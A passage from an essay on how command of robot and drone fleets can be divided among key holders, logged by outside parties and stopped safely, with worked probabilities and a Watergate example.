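Holders can also share a boss, which matters most for the coup argument. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. If one person can replace key holders until enough of them agree, a two-of-three rule only delays that person and attracts attention. At least one holder should therefore answer to someone else, such as a court, a legislature or a regulator with a fixed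 term. Changing the list of holders should require the same approvals as the order itself.

### Other ways to divide command

*Policies and Channels II*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, distinguishes separation of duty, which requires several people to take part in a critical task, from separation of function, which prevents one person from filling two complementary roles in it. Threshold approval is a form of separation of duty. Under separation of function, the person who requests an armed patrol couldn't also authorise it.

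Regional limits give each city or district its own fleet server and keys. Suppose a company divides 4,000 cars equally among ten cities, and each server has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year. Compared with a single server at the same risk, the average number of cars exposed stays at 40 a year, but the chance of at least one break-in rises from 1% to 9.6%. However, each break-in exposes only 400 cars, and the chance of losing all 4,000 at once becomes negligible. More frequent but smaller break-ins are usually preferable when losing the whole fleet could paralyse a country. This protection fails if one signing key still updates the software in all ten cities.

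Owner-held keys protect customers from the maker, as with the 50 customers who each sign orders for their own 200 robots, but they don't stop an owner from misusing the machines. An army that owns all its robots and holds all their keys is as centralised as a company that does the same. If each city's police force held the keys to its own robots, a national government could not command them all, though a local chief could still abuse the local ones.

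Logs kept by an outside party record who gave which order and when. Each new entry can include a hash of the one before, so that removing or changing an old entry visibly breaks every later link. The outside party would keep its own copy, because an operator could otherwise rewrite the whole chain. The public learned of the 2022 order to cut the drones' connection nearly three years after it was given. A log wouldn't have restored the connection, but Ukraine could have used one to find out within hours who had cut it.

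Military orders often have to stay secret, so the log could hold them as sealed entries that a court or a parliamentary committee could open later. Officers would probably still be more careful about giving an order if they expected someone to read it.

A stricter design would have robots reject any order that came without a signed receipt from the log keeper. This would prevent unrecorded orders, but it would also let the log keeper stop the fleet by withholding receipts. A crash of the log keeper's server would stop the fleet too. It would be safer to require receipts only for rare, far-reaching orders and let the robots finish routine work without them.

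### Who should be able to stop a fleet?

Starting a fleet and stopping it carry different risks, so they can have different keys. A sensible first rule might let any two of three key holders deploy a fleet of armed or heavy robots, and any one of them stop it. Every holder would then have a veto, and one who sees something wrong wouldn't have to persuade a colleague before using it.

With the same 1% figures, the chance that a thief can start the fleet is 0.0298%, and the chance that a thief can stop it is 2.97%, about 100 times higher. Adding more people who can each stop it makes the second figure worse:

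| People who can each stop the fleet | Chance that none is available | Chance that someone steals at least one credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 9.6% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 63% |

Three people are nearly always enough to ensure that somebody can stop the fleet. Each extra person adds little except another credential to steal, unless that person can notice dangers the others can't. A police officer at the scene of a fire can, which is a good reason to let the officer stop some robots, but not the whole fleet.

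The number of approvals required could therefore grow with the reach and length of a stop. Anyone standing next to a robot could press its emergency button. One operator could pause the robots in a city for 30 minutes, and a longer or wider stop would need a second person's approval. A saboteur with one stolen credential could then disrupt one city for half an hour, after which the company could cancel the credential. An operator with a genuine reason for a longer stop would have half an hour to get a colleague's approval. A stop order should also send each robot to a minimal risk condition, since the cars that froze on Wuhan's elevated roads were themselves a hazard.

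A stop credential is useless if the robots can't receive the stop order or if new software doesn't carry it out. A court or regulator that holds one should therefore also have a say over updates to the part of the software that carries out the order. Otherwise, an operator could use a routine update to remove the court's or regulator's power to stop the robots.

How easy it should be to stop a fleet of robots depends on what happens if they stop by mistake. If police robots at a demonstration stop, officers have to do the work themselves, which is a minor problem and arguably better for the crowd. If interceptor drones stop during an air raid, people may die, and an enemy would try very hard to cause such a stop. It makes sense to let a judge or a city official halt police robots with a single order, but to require several approvals before anyone can ground interceptor drones.
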